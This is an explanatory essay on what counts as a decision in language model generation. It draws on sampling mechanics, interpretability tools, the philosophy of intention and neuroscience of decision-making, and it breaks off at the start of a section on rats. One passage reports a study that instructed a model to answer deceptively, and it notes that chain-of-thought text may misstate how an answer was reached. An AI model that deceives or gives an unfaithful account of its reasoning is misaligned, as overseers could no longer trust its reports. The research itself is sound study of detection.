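# What counts as a decision or commitment in language model generation

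## What happens when a language model produces a token?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next word or piece of a word is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write everything this way, one piece at a time. Yet the people who build and study them say that a model "decides" to refuse a request, or "commits" to an answer halfway through a proof. One technical paper is titled *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Whether such words are more than a figure of speech depends partly on what happens between a question and its answer.

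Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot on 29 March whether an order that arrived on 3 March still qualifies for a refund under the shop's thirty-day policy. The model first writes that 3 March to 29 March is 26 days, which is less than 30, so the order is inside the window. It then answers "yes" and, if the shop has connected it to the payment system, may issue the refund. The model seems to have made a decision somewhere in this process, but it is surprisingly hard to say where. The network may have had the answer as soon as it had processed the question, in which case the written arithmetic didn't affect it. Or the answer may have depended on the model writing "26 days". One could also say that the model decided when it produced the word "yes", or when it issued the refund.

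### From text to scores

Software first splits the customer's message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The network converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (1,600 in the largest GPT-2), and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. One run of the network, from its input to a probability for every possible next token, is called a forward pass.

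Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which every layer adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of these networks, write the step at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h$ stands for the vectors, one for each position in the text. Attention (Attn) carries information between positions, so that what the network has computed at "3 March" can reach the position where it has to produce a number of days. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately, starting from $h'_\ell$, the vector after the attention output is added. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. At the last layer, multiplying the vector at the final position by a fixed matrix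 gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

### From scores to a token

A score can be any number, negative ones included, so it cannot serve as a probability as it stands. The softmax function converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. For a token with score $s_i$,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that comes from whoever runs the model and not from the network.

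Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and after the reasoning about the return window the network gives "yes" a score of 2, "no" a score of 1 and "perhaps" a score of 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives the token's probability. Temperature 0.5 doubles every score before the exponential is taken, which widens the gaps between the scores.

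| Token | Score | Probability at $T = 1$ | Probability at $T = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| no | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| perhaps | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

The next step is to choose one token using these probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, call this step decoding and treat it separately from the network. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. It gives "yes" at either temperature, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order. With the same network and the same text, it produces the same string on every run. Most systems sample instead, because greedy decoding tends to produce generic, repetitive prose.

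To sample a token, the software lays the probabilities end to end along the interval from 0 to 1, draws a random number, and picks the token whose segment contains it. At temperature 1, "yes" covers 0 to 0.665 and "no" covers 0.665 to 0.910, so a draw of 0.70 gives "no". At temperature 0.5, "yes" extends to 0.867, so the same draw gives "yes". The result also depends on the order of the tokens. If "perhaps" comes first and "yes" last, 0.70 gives "yes" at both temperatures. In a real vocabulary, thousands of unlikely tokens together have enough probability to spoil a text occasionally, so operators usually lower the temperature or exclude the least likely tokens before the draw.

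The network therefore only produces the scores. A second program, the sampler, applies the temperature and uses the random number to pick a token. It contains nothing about refunds or dates and would work the same way on any other set of scored options. Two copies of the shop's chatbot could do exactly the same computation over the same reasoning, and one could tell its customer "yes" and the other "no" because their random numbers differed. The division of work between network and sampler is clear, but philosophers can dispute whether a word produced this way counts as chosen.

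The software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Greedy decoding and sampling both take one forward pass per token, according to the lecture notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, so a 300-token reply takes 300 passes. The next pass receives the new token but no record of how it was chosen. If "no" was sampled with a probability of 0.245, the network continues from a text that contains "no", though it can still recompute from the earlier words that "yes" was more likely.

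Predicting the next token is the objective that shaped the network in its first round of training, but it doesn't describe what the trained network does to meet that objective. Developers also train the network further for other ends, such as following instructions. Inferring that a network can't decide anything because it only scores next tokens is an example of what Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the redescription fallacy. Scott Alexander makes a similar point in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* by comparing training to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction even though humans don't think by calculating how to reproduce. Rejecting this inference doesn't show that language models do make decisions.

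### Reasoning before the answer, and acting after it

In the exchange, the model wrote out a calculation before it answered. Such text is called a chain of thought, and it helps partly because of the loop just described. A forward pass does a fixed amount of computation because it has a fixed number of layers. Each token of reasoning adds another pass, and the reasoning also puts intermediate results, such as "26 days", into the text, where all later passes can use them.

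Developers now train models to reason at length, largely through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever reasoning led to good answers. These reasoning models use special markers to separate the chain of thought from the final answer, and many products show the user only the answer or a summary of the reasoning. The reasoning may not be an accurate record of how the model arrived at its answer, even though it reads like one. The same network might have given "yes" without the arithmetic, and Datta and colleagues allow for that possibility by also collecting the answer a model gives before its first sentence of reasoning.

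An agent is a language model in a loop with tools. The model writes a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a tool and supplies the details, such as a refund function with an order number and an amount. Ordinary software recognizes the format, runs the tool and appends the result to the text, and the next forward pass starts from there. The model generates the call like any other text, with scores and a draw for each token, and Datta and colleagues can treat the name of a tool or the wording of a search query as one more kind of "answer". A tool call differs in its effect outside the model, which in this example is a completed payment.

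### How researchers look for the answer before it appears

The finished text shows what a model answered, but not when the answer became fixed or what produced it. Researchers study these questions mostly with four tools, and much of the disagreement about "decisions" in language models comes from drawing conclusions that a tool's output can't support.

The simplest method, forced answering, changes the text and leaves the network alone. A researcher cuts the reasoning off at some point and makes the model answer at once. Datta and colleagues do this after every sentence. They insert the marker that ends the reasoning, add the opening words of an answer and record what follows, which gives them a series of answers for a single chain of thought. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) work with multiple-choice questions. Instead of sampling an answer, they apply the softmax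 to the scores of the four options, which gives them a degree of confidence along with the answer. If the shop's model gives "yes" when a researcher interrupts it after "26 days", and again at every later point, then its answer was recoverable from that sentence on. Forced answering measures only this timing. *Drop the Act* (2026) distinguishes the timing of an answer from whether the written steps entail it and whether they caused it. The interruption also creates a text that the model might never have written by itself.

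The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020), tracks a model's guess at the next token from layer to layer within a single forward pass, rather than from sentence to sentence as forced answers do. A model normally converts only the last layer's vector into scores. The lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, as if the network had stopped there. In GPT-2, the early guesses are often nonsense or words of the right grammatical type, and they get closer to the final word in later layers, often settling well before the last one. But when a passage called for a repeat of the word "plasma", the correct guess appeared only in the very last layers.

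The logit lens assumes that middle layers store information in the same format as the last one, which is not true of some models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose and colleagues report that it gave no interpretable guesses before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, and they trained a correction for each layer. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a newer version, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It estimates which words a given vector makes the model more likely to write, at that point or later, on average over a thousand prompts. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, reports that the core results also hold in another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, but says the lens will probably miss some concepts and produce false positives. Barez and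 colleagues stress that the original logit lens is correlational, so a word that a researcher can read off a middle layer may play no part in what the network does next.

The same caution applies with more force to probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity. A probe trained on vectors of this activity from many chains of thought, along with their final answers, may learn to predict "yes" from activity that precedes the word. Boppana and colleagues use probes this way. A probe's success is evidence that the information is present, but it doesn't show that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare the situation to throwing block letters into a pond, where a good enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples even though the pond doesn't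 use that information.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how far the activity a probe reads can differ from the activity that affects a model's output. They instructed Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when judging factual statements true or false, and broke its internal activity into components. They then compared the components that a truth probe weighted most with those to which the model's output was most sensitive. The two lists had about 12% in common. Removing components from the shared part changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing components that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, compared with 1% for components picked at random. The study covers one model on one task, but it shows that a probe can rely on activity that has relatively little effect on the answer.

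Researchers test whether part of a model's internal activity affects its output by changing that activity. Steering adds a chosen direction $v$ to the residual stream during the forward pass, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Researchers often compute $v$ by taking the average vector before one kind of output, such as "yes", and subtracting the average before another, such as "no". If steering against that direction changes the answer from "yes" to "no", the direction has a causal influence on the answer. Two runs may also differ by chance when tokens are sampled, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses greedy decoding to ensure that any change in the output comes from steering.

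Even a clean result of this kind shows how the network behaves when pushed, and the undisturbed network may reach its answer by another route. Barez and colleagues add that a direction that works for one task may fail on another, and that a single push can affect several features at once. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering one behavior altered others, for 67 behaviors in three models, and found widespread side effects.

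### Four places where a decision could lie

The exchange about the refund contains four candidates for a decision. The first is the token, the step at which the model wrote "yes" rather than "no". The second is the settled answer. At some point, perhaps well before the model wrote it, "yes" became the preferred answer and remained so. Researchers usually locate that point with forced answers. The third is the plan or unspoken choice, which would be something the network holds over many tokens without writing it down. The shop's model might already have an offer of store credit lined up for its last sentence while writing its first. The fourth is the action in the world, the refund, which changes the customer's bank balance whatever the model writes next.

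## What do philosophers require of a decision?

Testing these four candidates requires a standard, and philosophers have developed several by thinking about people. We first need to distinguish three senses of "commitment", because evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

### Three senses of commitment

Suppose Nadia has job offers from a firm in Leeds and another in Bristol, and has to sign a contract by Friday. By Monday she prefers Leeds. If a friend made her choose on the spot at any time after that, she would name Leeds, and on Friday she signs with Leeds. Her preference has settled by Monday, meaning that it stays the same until she expresses it. But on Monday she is still comparing salaries and rents, and she could truthfully say that she hasn't decided.

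On Wednesday the Bristol firm calls and asks for an answer. Nadia wants to keep the offer open a little longer, so she says she will take the job, although she hasn't decided to go and rather expects she won't. She has given an undertaking. The firm may reject its other candidates because of what she said, and it can hold her to account if she doesn't turn up.

On Thursday evening she makes up her mind to go to Leeds. She stops comparing the offers and starts looking for a flat near the Leeds office. She now has an intention, a state that settles what to do, resists reconsideration and guides further planning. She hasn't told anyone, so the Leeds firm has no claim on her yet.

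A person can also form an intention without her preference having settled. A month earlier, Nadia had firmly decided to stay in her old job, and she changed her mind only when her employer cut her hours. Her intention to stay was real, but her preference had not settled, because it later changed. An observer can tell when a preference settled only by looking back. Forced answers measure settling, so in Nadia's case they would show what happened on Monday but not what happened on Thursday.

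### Deciding as an act

Most philosophers of action would say the decision happened on Thursday evening. Alfred Mele, in *Free Will and Neuroscience*, defines decisions to do things as "momentary actions of forming an intention to do them". On this account, deliberation may go on for days, but it is not part of the decision. Deciding consists in forming the intention, so the intention does not arrive afterward. Decisions can be about the present or the future. Mele contrasts the intention to click a "save" button now with the intention to fly to Brussels in three days.

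Deciding normally presupposes that the matter was open. Haggard, Mele and colleagues, in *Free Will Lexicon*, a glossary they wrote for applicants for research grants, describe many choices as responses to uncertainty about what to do. Someone who unlocks the same office door every morning intends to unlock it, and does so intentionally, but may never have decided to, because the question didn't come up. (They do allow a looser use of "choose", for a hungry person who takes a favorite meal over a banana without a moment's doubt.)

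Mele accepts that people often come to intend something without any act of deciding. In *Dual-System Theory and the Role of Consciousness*, Schlosser suggests that forming an intention is arguably an action only if some further desire or intention motivates it, such as the desire to settle the question at hand. Otherwise the person acquires the intention without deciding to.

Some philosophers go further and doubt that deciding is an action even when a person has deliberated. Galen Strawson calls the step from reasoning to choice a rational reflex, with only occasional exceptions. Wayne Wu finds it plausible that people control their deliberation, which then ends automatically in a decision. Shepherd (2014), in *Deciding as Intentional Action*, describes the problem that makes this view attractive. When the basketball player Magic Johnson made a hook shot late in a 1987 NBA Finals game, a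 definite idea of what he was trying to do guided his movements. A few seconds earlier he had decided not to shoot from further out, and no intention could have guided that decision in the same way. If he had already intended to decide against shooting, he would have had nothing left to decide. At most he intended to decide what to do, which left the answer open, so it is unclear how he controlled which answer he reached.

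Shepherd's own solution retains the view that deciding is an action, and it attributes the control to skilled deliberation and to attention at the moment of decision. Deliberation requires a goal that organizes the sequence of thoughts. Shepherd imagines a system that can form and recombine all kinds of representations, but in which a random trigger determines which ones come up. Its mind would only wander, because it would have no such goal.

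The dispute over the last step matters less for a test of language models than it might seem to. Strawson and Wu agree that deliberation ends in a choice, and deny only that the person performs the last step. If they are right, an automatic last step can't disqualify a network from deciding, because the last step is automatic in people too. If Mele and Shepherd are right, a model has to meet a harder condition, and it isn't obvious what would meet it.

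### What an intention does

Both sides describe a decision partly by the intention it produces, so their accounts depend partly on what an intention is. Michael Bratman's account, the most influential, describes intentions by the roles they play for creatures who plan. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), he uses the example of his own intention to fly home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. The intention controls his conduct. If he plans to take a cab at six and sees that it is six, he will normally at least try to take one. The intention also raises the problem of how to get from his hotel to the airport. And it has to fit his other plans. An afternoon limousine would get him there, but he has arranged to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he considers only the cab and the bus, and weighs speed and convenience against cost.

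Desires don't have to fit together in this way. Bratman (1984) points out in *Two Faces of Intention* that a person can want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today while knowing there isn't time for both, although it would be irrational to intend both.

Finally, an intention resists reconsideration, which Bratman calls "a defining feature". Donald Davidson had compared an intention to an interim report on what currently looks best, which no longer counts once that view changes. Bratman replies that thinking again takes time and can upset other plans. Suppose someone has chosen the theater over a piano concert and finds on arrival that the tickets are more expensive than expected. Comparing the two again might favor the concert, but the gain from switching would be too small to justify the trouble of comparing. It is then reasonable to go into the theater, even though someone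 deciding from scratch would reasonably have gone to the concert.

This example gives a stricter test than persistence alone. Bratman distinguishes it from cases in which the original reasons are still strong enough that the person would reach the same conclusion by starting again. In those cases, the stability comes from the reasons, not the intention. A system that worked out the same answer afresh at every step would look just as stable without retaining an intention, so experiments on whether models keep to a plan have to rule this out.

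Aiming at a result isn't enough to count as intending it either. Bratman imagines someone playing two difficult video games at once, one with each hand, who knows that the machines will shut down if both targets are about to be hit. Trying for both is sensible because it raises the chance of hitting one. If trying to hit a target meant intending to hit it, the player would be irrational, because he would have two intentions that he knew he couldn't fulfill together. Since he isn't irrational, Bratman concludes that he can hit a target intentionally without having intended to hit that particular target. By the same reasoning, behavior that steers towards a goal doesn't prove an intention to reach it.

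Philosophers still argue about what sort of state does these jobs. Sinhababu argues in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* that a desire paired with a belief can do them all, without a third kind of state. Others, following Elizabeth Anscombe, treat intending an action as already being under way with it, however little one has done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) raises a difficulty for this view. A person who intends to walk home by the shortest route but has taken a wrong turn still has the intention, yet is hardly on the way to doing what they intend. Bratman's list of jobs is more useful for judging an unfamiliar system than settling this dispute would be, because one can look for the jobs without knowing what does them.

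In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Richard Holton defines resolutions as intentions that serve partly to defeat contrary inclinations the person expects to have. Someone who drops a plan to eat at one restaurant because another now appeals more is merely fickle. Someone who resolves to work all evening, foreseeing the temptation to go out, and then goes out is weak-willed. But someone who resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like, and carries on after a day of terrible thirst, is stubborn. Ginet's review of Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009) describes a later version of the account, in which a resolution includes a second intention not to abandon the first when tempted.

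Nobody can form an intention just because having it would be useful. In a puzzle that Ginet takes up from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, a person will get a huge reward on Tuesday if, on Monday, they intend to drink a toxin on Wednesday. By Wednesday they will already have the money and no reason to drink. Holton thinks that people who know they would reconsider then probably can't form the resolution at all. Intentions seem to depend on reasons for the action, and a payment for having the intention doesn't give the person a reason to drink.

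### Picking and choosing

Holton observes that people often choose without judging any option to be best, sometimes because they are indifferent and more often because they lack the time to work it out. In "Picking and Choosing", Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser call taking an option when indifferent "picking". They reserve "choosing" for cases where taking one option is "determined by the differences in one's preferences over them", as Cass Sunstein quotes them in *Picking vs. Choosing*.

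The traditional example of picking is a hungry man with two identical dates in front of him. Pettigrew, reviewing Ullmann-Margalit's *Normal Rationality*, highlights her and Morgenbesser's point that picking is far more common than this example suggests. A shopper can pick between two cans of soup that aren't identical, as long as she knows of no difference that matters. Stone (2011) argues in *The Concept of Picking* that when reasons fail to single out an option, the agent falls back on a causal process unrelated to reasons. Stone nevertheless distinguishes picking from tossing a coin to decide.

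When the shopper picks a can of soup, reasons explain why she takes soup rather than bleach, and why taking one of the cans is better than standing in the aisle. They don't explain why she takes that particular can. A person who picks can still form a full intention afterwards. Bratman notes that people sometimes settle in advance on one of several equally attractive options. A traveler who picks between two equally good trains can plan the rest of the day around the one picked.

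Shoppers also make what Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser call second-order decisions, about how to make such selections. A shopper who is indifferent between the cans might decide always to take the left-hand one. An observer who saw this every week could wrongly conclude that the shopper prefers cans on the left. Consistent output is therefore weak evidence of a preference in any system that could be following a fixed rule for breaking ties.

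### Deciding what to do and deciding what is true

Mele's definition covers only practical decisions. People also "decide" that a witness is lying or that a sum is correct, but Haggard and colleagues distinguish this from deciding what to do. The shop's chatbot faced a factual question, whether the order was inside the thirty-day window, and a practical one, whether to issue the refund.

Both start from uncertainty and end in a state the person can rely on from then on, but the states differ. On the AITEC Philosophy Podcast (*#26 Iwan Williams*), the philosopher Iwan Williams contrasts believing there is beer in the fridge with intending to put some there. The belief is supposed to match what is in the fridge, while the intention, if all goes well, changes what is in the fridge to match it. Different considerations are also relevant to the two questions. A customer's terrible month might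 be a reason to pay the refund, but it isn't evidence that the order arrived on 3 March.

The distinction between deciding what to do and deciding what is true is open to dispute. Marušić and Schwenkler argue in *Intending is Believing* that to intend to do something just is to believe, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will do it. If so, deciding what to do also ends in a belief. But even on their view, the reasoning that supports an intention is practical, so the two questions remain different.

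Much of the experimental work on models concerns questions of fact. Boppana and colleagues' multiple-choice questions have correct answers, and so do Tiwari and colleagues' true-or-false statements. When a model's answer to such a question settles, the nearest human comparison is making up one's mind about what is true. The practical question of whether to write the answer that the evidence supports can still arise. Tiwari and colleagues separated this question from the factual one with an instruction to answer deceptively.

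### Deciding as a pattern in behavior

The accounts so far look for a decision among the agent's own states and acts, whereas interpretationists start with the observer. They hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them is the best way to explain and predict what it does. Daniel Dennett, who developed the best-known version, called this taking the "intentional stance". The observer assumes that the system is rational, works out what it should believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will act accordingly. If an opponent can anticipate a chess program's moves by supposing that it has decided to attack on the left, then on this view it has decided to, whatever goes on inside it.

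Dennett holds that attributing a desire or decision to something is justified only if it captures something that simpler descriptions miss. This is his reply to the objection that his account applies to far too many things. A lectern could be credited with a desire to stay where it is, and the prediction would be correct, but people could make the same prediction without mentioning a desire. He was willing to treat a thermostat, which "wants" the room at 20 degrees and "decides" to turn on the boiler, as a minimal case at the bottom of a scale that leads up to people.

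Ned Block devised a harder case, a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. Treating it as a thoughtful speaker would predict its replies very well, although it only looks up entries in a table. Interpretationists can answer that nobody could build such a table, so any real system with the same abilities must work in some other way. This is a fair answer about real machines, but it is also a partial concession, because it makes what happens inside the system relevant.

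In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein apply interpretationism to language models, along with the rival tradition of representationalism, which looks for internal representations. They think the crucial question is whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough that promoting goals is the best explanation of them. They find the behavior of models in games suggestive but not decisive. Their caution partly answers the charge that interpretationism is too permissive. If trivially rewording a request changes what a chatbot seems to be pursuing, attributing a goal to it predicts its behavior badly, so the attribution fails by the interpretationist's own standard.

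### Six criteria

Williams doubts that there is a simple yes-or-no answer to whether language models have intentions. He suggests that intention may be a cluster of features, and that a system can have some of them without the others. Decisions can be treated the same way, using six features from the accounts above.

1. Live alternatives. The system has more than one option, and which it will take is still open from its own point of view. Picking and choosing both require this, and so do Mele's central cases of deciding. An intention can exist without it, as with the office door. The options don't have to be open in a deeper sense, since many philosophers hold that earlier causes can fully determine even a free action.
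2. Sensitivity to reasons. Different considerations would have led to a different selection. Choosing requires this by definition, while picking requires it only in narrowing down the options. Interpretationists need a good deal of it, because they predict a system by assuming that it is rational.
3. Settling. One option becomes preferred and stays preferred until the system expresses it. Mele, Bratman and Holton require that the agent settle on a course of action, but they allow for a later change of mind.
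4. Causal control of what follows. The state in which the process ends helps to produce what the system does next. Bratman requires this of every intention, and Mele's account brings it in through the intention that a decision forms. A strict interpretationist doesn't require anyone to find such a state.
5. Stability. The selection holds up against minor changes in the reasons for it and gives way to major ones. Bratman requires this and Holton requires more of it for resolutions. Mele's definition of deciding doesn't mention it, and it hardly applies to a decision to click a button now.
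6. Ownership by the system. The selection is the system's own, and not something that merely happens to it or that something else does for it. Mele is the strictest here, because he requires an action. Wu requires control over the deliberation but not over its last step, and interpretationists credit the decision to whatever system their predictions are about.

People don't always meet all six requirements when they decide. Someone who picks a can of soup has no reason to take that can rather than the one next to it, and may put it back a second later without being fickle. Undertakings are not on the list because Nadia gave one on Wednesday without having decided to go to Bristol.

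Philosophers disagree about whether a decision requires consciousness. Haggard and colleagues let researchers speak of unconscious intentions if they say they are doing so. Schlosser requires a conscious intention somewhere in the history of an intentional action, but not necessarily at the time of the action. Most people seem to care about consciousness when they judge responsibility. In an experiment by Shepherd that Nahmias, Allen and Loveall describe in *When Do Robots have Free Will?*, participants read about a humanoid robot that found a wallet and either stole or returned it. They were more inclined to call the robot free and responsible if the story described it as conscious. The experiment measured judgments about freedom and blame, though, and a robot might decide to keep a wallet without being to blame for it.

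## How do neuroscientists tell that an animal has decided?

A rat can't report when it made up its mind, as Nadia can about Leeds, so neuroscientists have had to find signs of a decision that don't depend on testimony. Their methods are also useful for thinking about language models, because a model's written account of how it reached an answer may be inaccurate.

Gold and Shadlen (2007), in *The Neural Basis of Decision Making*, define a decision as "a deliberative process that results in the commitment to a categorical proposition". They compare it to a jury weighing evidence before settling on a verdict. Shadlen and Kiani (2013), in *Decision Making as a Window on Cognition*, extend the definition to plans of action and choices based on value, so it covers deciding what to do as well as what is true. Gold and Shadlen use "deliberative" in a weaker sense than philosophers would. They mean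 only that the process combines several sources of information over time, and it needn't be rational.

### Adding up evidence until there is enough

A jury has to judge which way the evidence points and when it has heard enough. Gold and Shadlen illustrate both judgments with a bag that holds a fair coin and a trick coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Someone draws one of the coins and may toss it as often as they like before saying which it is.

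A head is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as likely with the trick coin as with the fair one, and a tail is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 times as likely. Taking logarithms turns these ratios into weights that can be added, +0.182 for a head and −0.223 for a tail. The running total is the decision variable. For an error rate of 5%, the person stops and answers "trick" when the total reaches log 19, about 2.94, or "fair" when it reaches −2.94. At either bound, the tosses so far are 19 times as likely with one coin as with the other. Reaching a bound takes at least 17 tosses if all are heads or 14 if all are tails, and about 130 on average.

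This procedure needs the fewest tosses on average for a given error rate. The statistician Abraham Wald developed it during the Second World War to check batches of munitions, and Alan Turing found the same method while breaking German codes.

The example also shows how commitment differs from settling. Suppose the total rises above zero on the third toss, stays there, and reaches the upper bound on the 130th. A friend who demanded an answer at any time after the third toss would have heard "trick", so forced answers would show that the preference had settled by then. But the person was still counting, and a long enough run of tails before the 130th toss would have changed the answer. Neuroscientists use "commitment" for what happens at the 130th toss, when the person stops adding tosses to the total and further tails no longer make a difference.

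### The drift-diffusion model

Evidence from a moving image or a stream of sounds doesn't come in separate tosses, so researchers usually work with a continuous version, the drift-diffusion model. The running total $x$ starts at 0, and in each short interval $\Delta t$ it changes by

$$\Delta x = v\,\Delta t + s\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\varepsilon$$

Here $v$ is the drift, the average rate at which the evidence favors the correct option. The noise has strength $s$, and $\varepsilon$ is a fresh random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The process stops with a correct choice if $x$ reaches $+a$ and with an error if it reaches $-a$.

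The coin example gives the accuracy of such a process. With normally distributed noise, the log likelihood ratio of a step $\Delta x$ for drift $+v$ over drift $-v$ is $2v\,\Delta x/s^2$. Adding up the steps gives $2vx/s^2$, so every path that ends at $+a$ is $e^{2va/s^2}$ times as likely with drift $+v$ as with drift $-v$.

Let $p$ be the probability of reaching $+a$ when the drift is $+v$. Reaching $+a$ when the drift is $-v$ is the mirror image of making an error, so its probability is $1-p$. It follows that $p = e^{2va/s^2}(1-p)$, which rearranges to

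$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2va/s^2}}$$

The mean decision time $T$ follows from the average position at which the process stops. Since the noise averages out to zero, that position is $vT$. It is also $ap - a(1-p)$, because the process stops at $+a$ with probability $p$ and otherwise at $-a$. Setting the two equal gives

$$T = \frac{a(2p-1)}{v} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh\left(\frac{va}{s^2}\right)$$

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. With drift and noise both equal to 1, doubling the bound has the following effect.

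| Bound $a$ | Probability correct | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 1.93 |

With a higher bound, errors fall from 12% to 2%, and decisions take about two and a half times as long. The height of the bound therefore controls both speed and accuracy, which makes the model unusually easy to test. Shadlen and Kiani describe experiments in which researchers fitted the model to a monkey's reaction times, and the fitted model predicted well how often the monkey would be right at each level of difficulty.

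When the drift is zero, the noise alone eventually carries the total to one of the bounds, after an average time of $a^2/s^2$. An animal looking at an image with no overall direction of motion therefore still ends up choosing a direction. Chance fluctuations in what it sees push the total one way or the other, and they count as evidence in the process that produces the choice. So the animal isn't indifferent in the way a shopper is between two cans of soup, even though its choice looks like picking because nothing in the image favors either side.

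With constant bounds and evidence of a given strength, the simple model predicts that errors take as long on average as correct choices, because each path to the wrong bound mirrors a path to the right one. But in experiments like those with the monkeys, errors usually take longer. According to Shadlen and Kiani, most psychologists gave up on the model for this reason, but too early, because the bounds don't have to be constant. If the total is still near zero after a long time, the evidence is probably weak and waiting for more is a poor use of time, so it makes sense to accept a lower bound. Errors then come late because they are more common when the bound is low. The brain seems to get the same effect by adding an urgency signal, which grows with time whatever the evidence, to the totals for all the options, so an animal may commit partly because time has passed.

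Researchers need recordings from neurons to tell whether a brain works this way. Behavior alone isn't enough because, as O'Connell, Shadlen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making*, models with quite different mechanisms can predict similar choices.

### What accumulates in a monkey's brain, and what stops it

In the standard experiment, a monkey watches a patch of moving dots. Some dots move together to the left or right while the others move at random, and the monkey reports the overall direction by looking at a target on that side. It may answer as soon as it is ready. As the monkey watches, many neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, a part of the parietal cortex involved in eye movements, become more active, and their activity rises faster when more of the dots move together.

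That finding came from averages over many trials, and averaging removes the noise that the model depends on. It can also mislead, because activity that jumps abruptly at a different time in each trial looks like a smooth ramp once averaged. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, avoided these problems by recording 54 to 203 neurons at once in two monkeys and combining the neurons' activity into a single number that they could follow through one trial.

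On single trials this number wandered up and down instead of climbing steadily. Its spread across trials grew with time, as the drift-diffusion model predicts for a sum of independent random steps. The correlation between its values at two moments fell as the moments got further apart, also as the model predicts. A decoder trained to predict the monkey's choice from the neurons' activity did about as well as one trained on simulated data from the model. A decoder trained only on activity 450 milliseconds after the motion began worked nearly as well at other times, so one number seems to capture most of this area's information about the choice. Much of the signal came from the roughly one in seven neurons that respond to the place where one of the targets appeared.

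These recordings are good evidence of accumulation, but Shadlen and Kiani stress that a running total is not yet a decision. Something has to respond when the total is high enough. Stine, Trautmann and colleagues (2023), in *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, looked for this mechanism in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that receives signals from the parietal area and helps produce eye movements. They recorded from both areas at once. Average activity looked similar in the two areas, but on single trials parietal activity drifted while neurons in the colliculus fired in bursts, with a large burst beginning about 150 milliseconds before the eye movement.

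To test whether the colliculus sets the bound, the researchers injected a neuron-silencing drug into a small part of it on one side of the brain. The drift-diffusion model predicts a distinctive pattern if the drug raises the bound for one of the two choices. The monkey should make that choice less often and take longer over it. It should also become more sensitive to the motion, because its decisions now rest on more evidence.

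All three things happened. The improvement in sensitivity is the most informative, because a drug that only made the monkey sluggish or reluctant to look to one side wouldn't be expected to help it see which way the dots were moving. The researchers estimated that the bound for the affected side rose by 32%, compared with 7% after an injection of salt water. Choices of that side took 0.18 seconds longer, while simple eye movements on instruction slowed by only 0.05 seconds. The parietal neurons reached a higher level of activity before the monkey answered, as expected if the stopping mechanism lies further along and now needs a stronger signal.

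The result has limits. A raised bound explained only part of the monkeys' bias, and the researchers had to add a shift in the evidence to explain the rest. On about 10% of trials the colliculus produced a burst with no eye movement, so a burst doesn't always end the deliberation. The monkeys also answered by moving their eyes, which the colliculus helps control, so decisions that lead to other actions may end elsewhere in the brain. Stine told Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute that whether more complicated decisions end in the same way is "a big question for us now".

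### Timing a commitment that nobody can see

A monkey in this experiment moves almost as soon as it has decided, so it is hard to show that its commitment is anything more than the start of the movement. Luo, Kim and colleagues separated commitment from movement by making rats wait (*Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, 2025).

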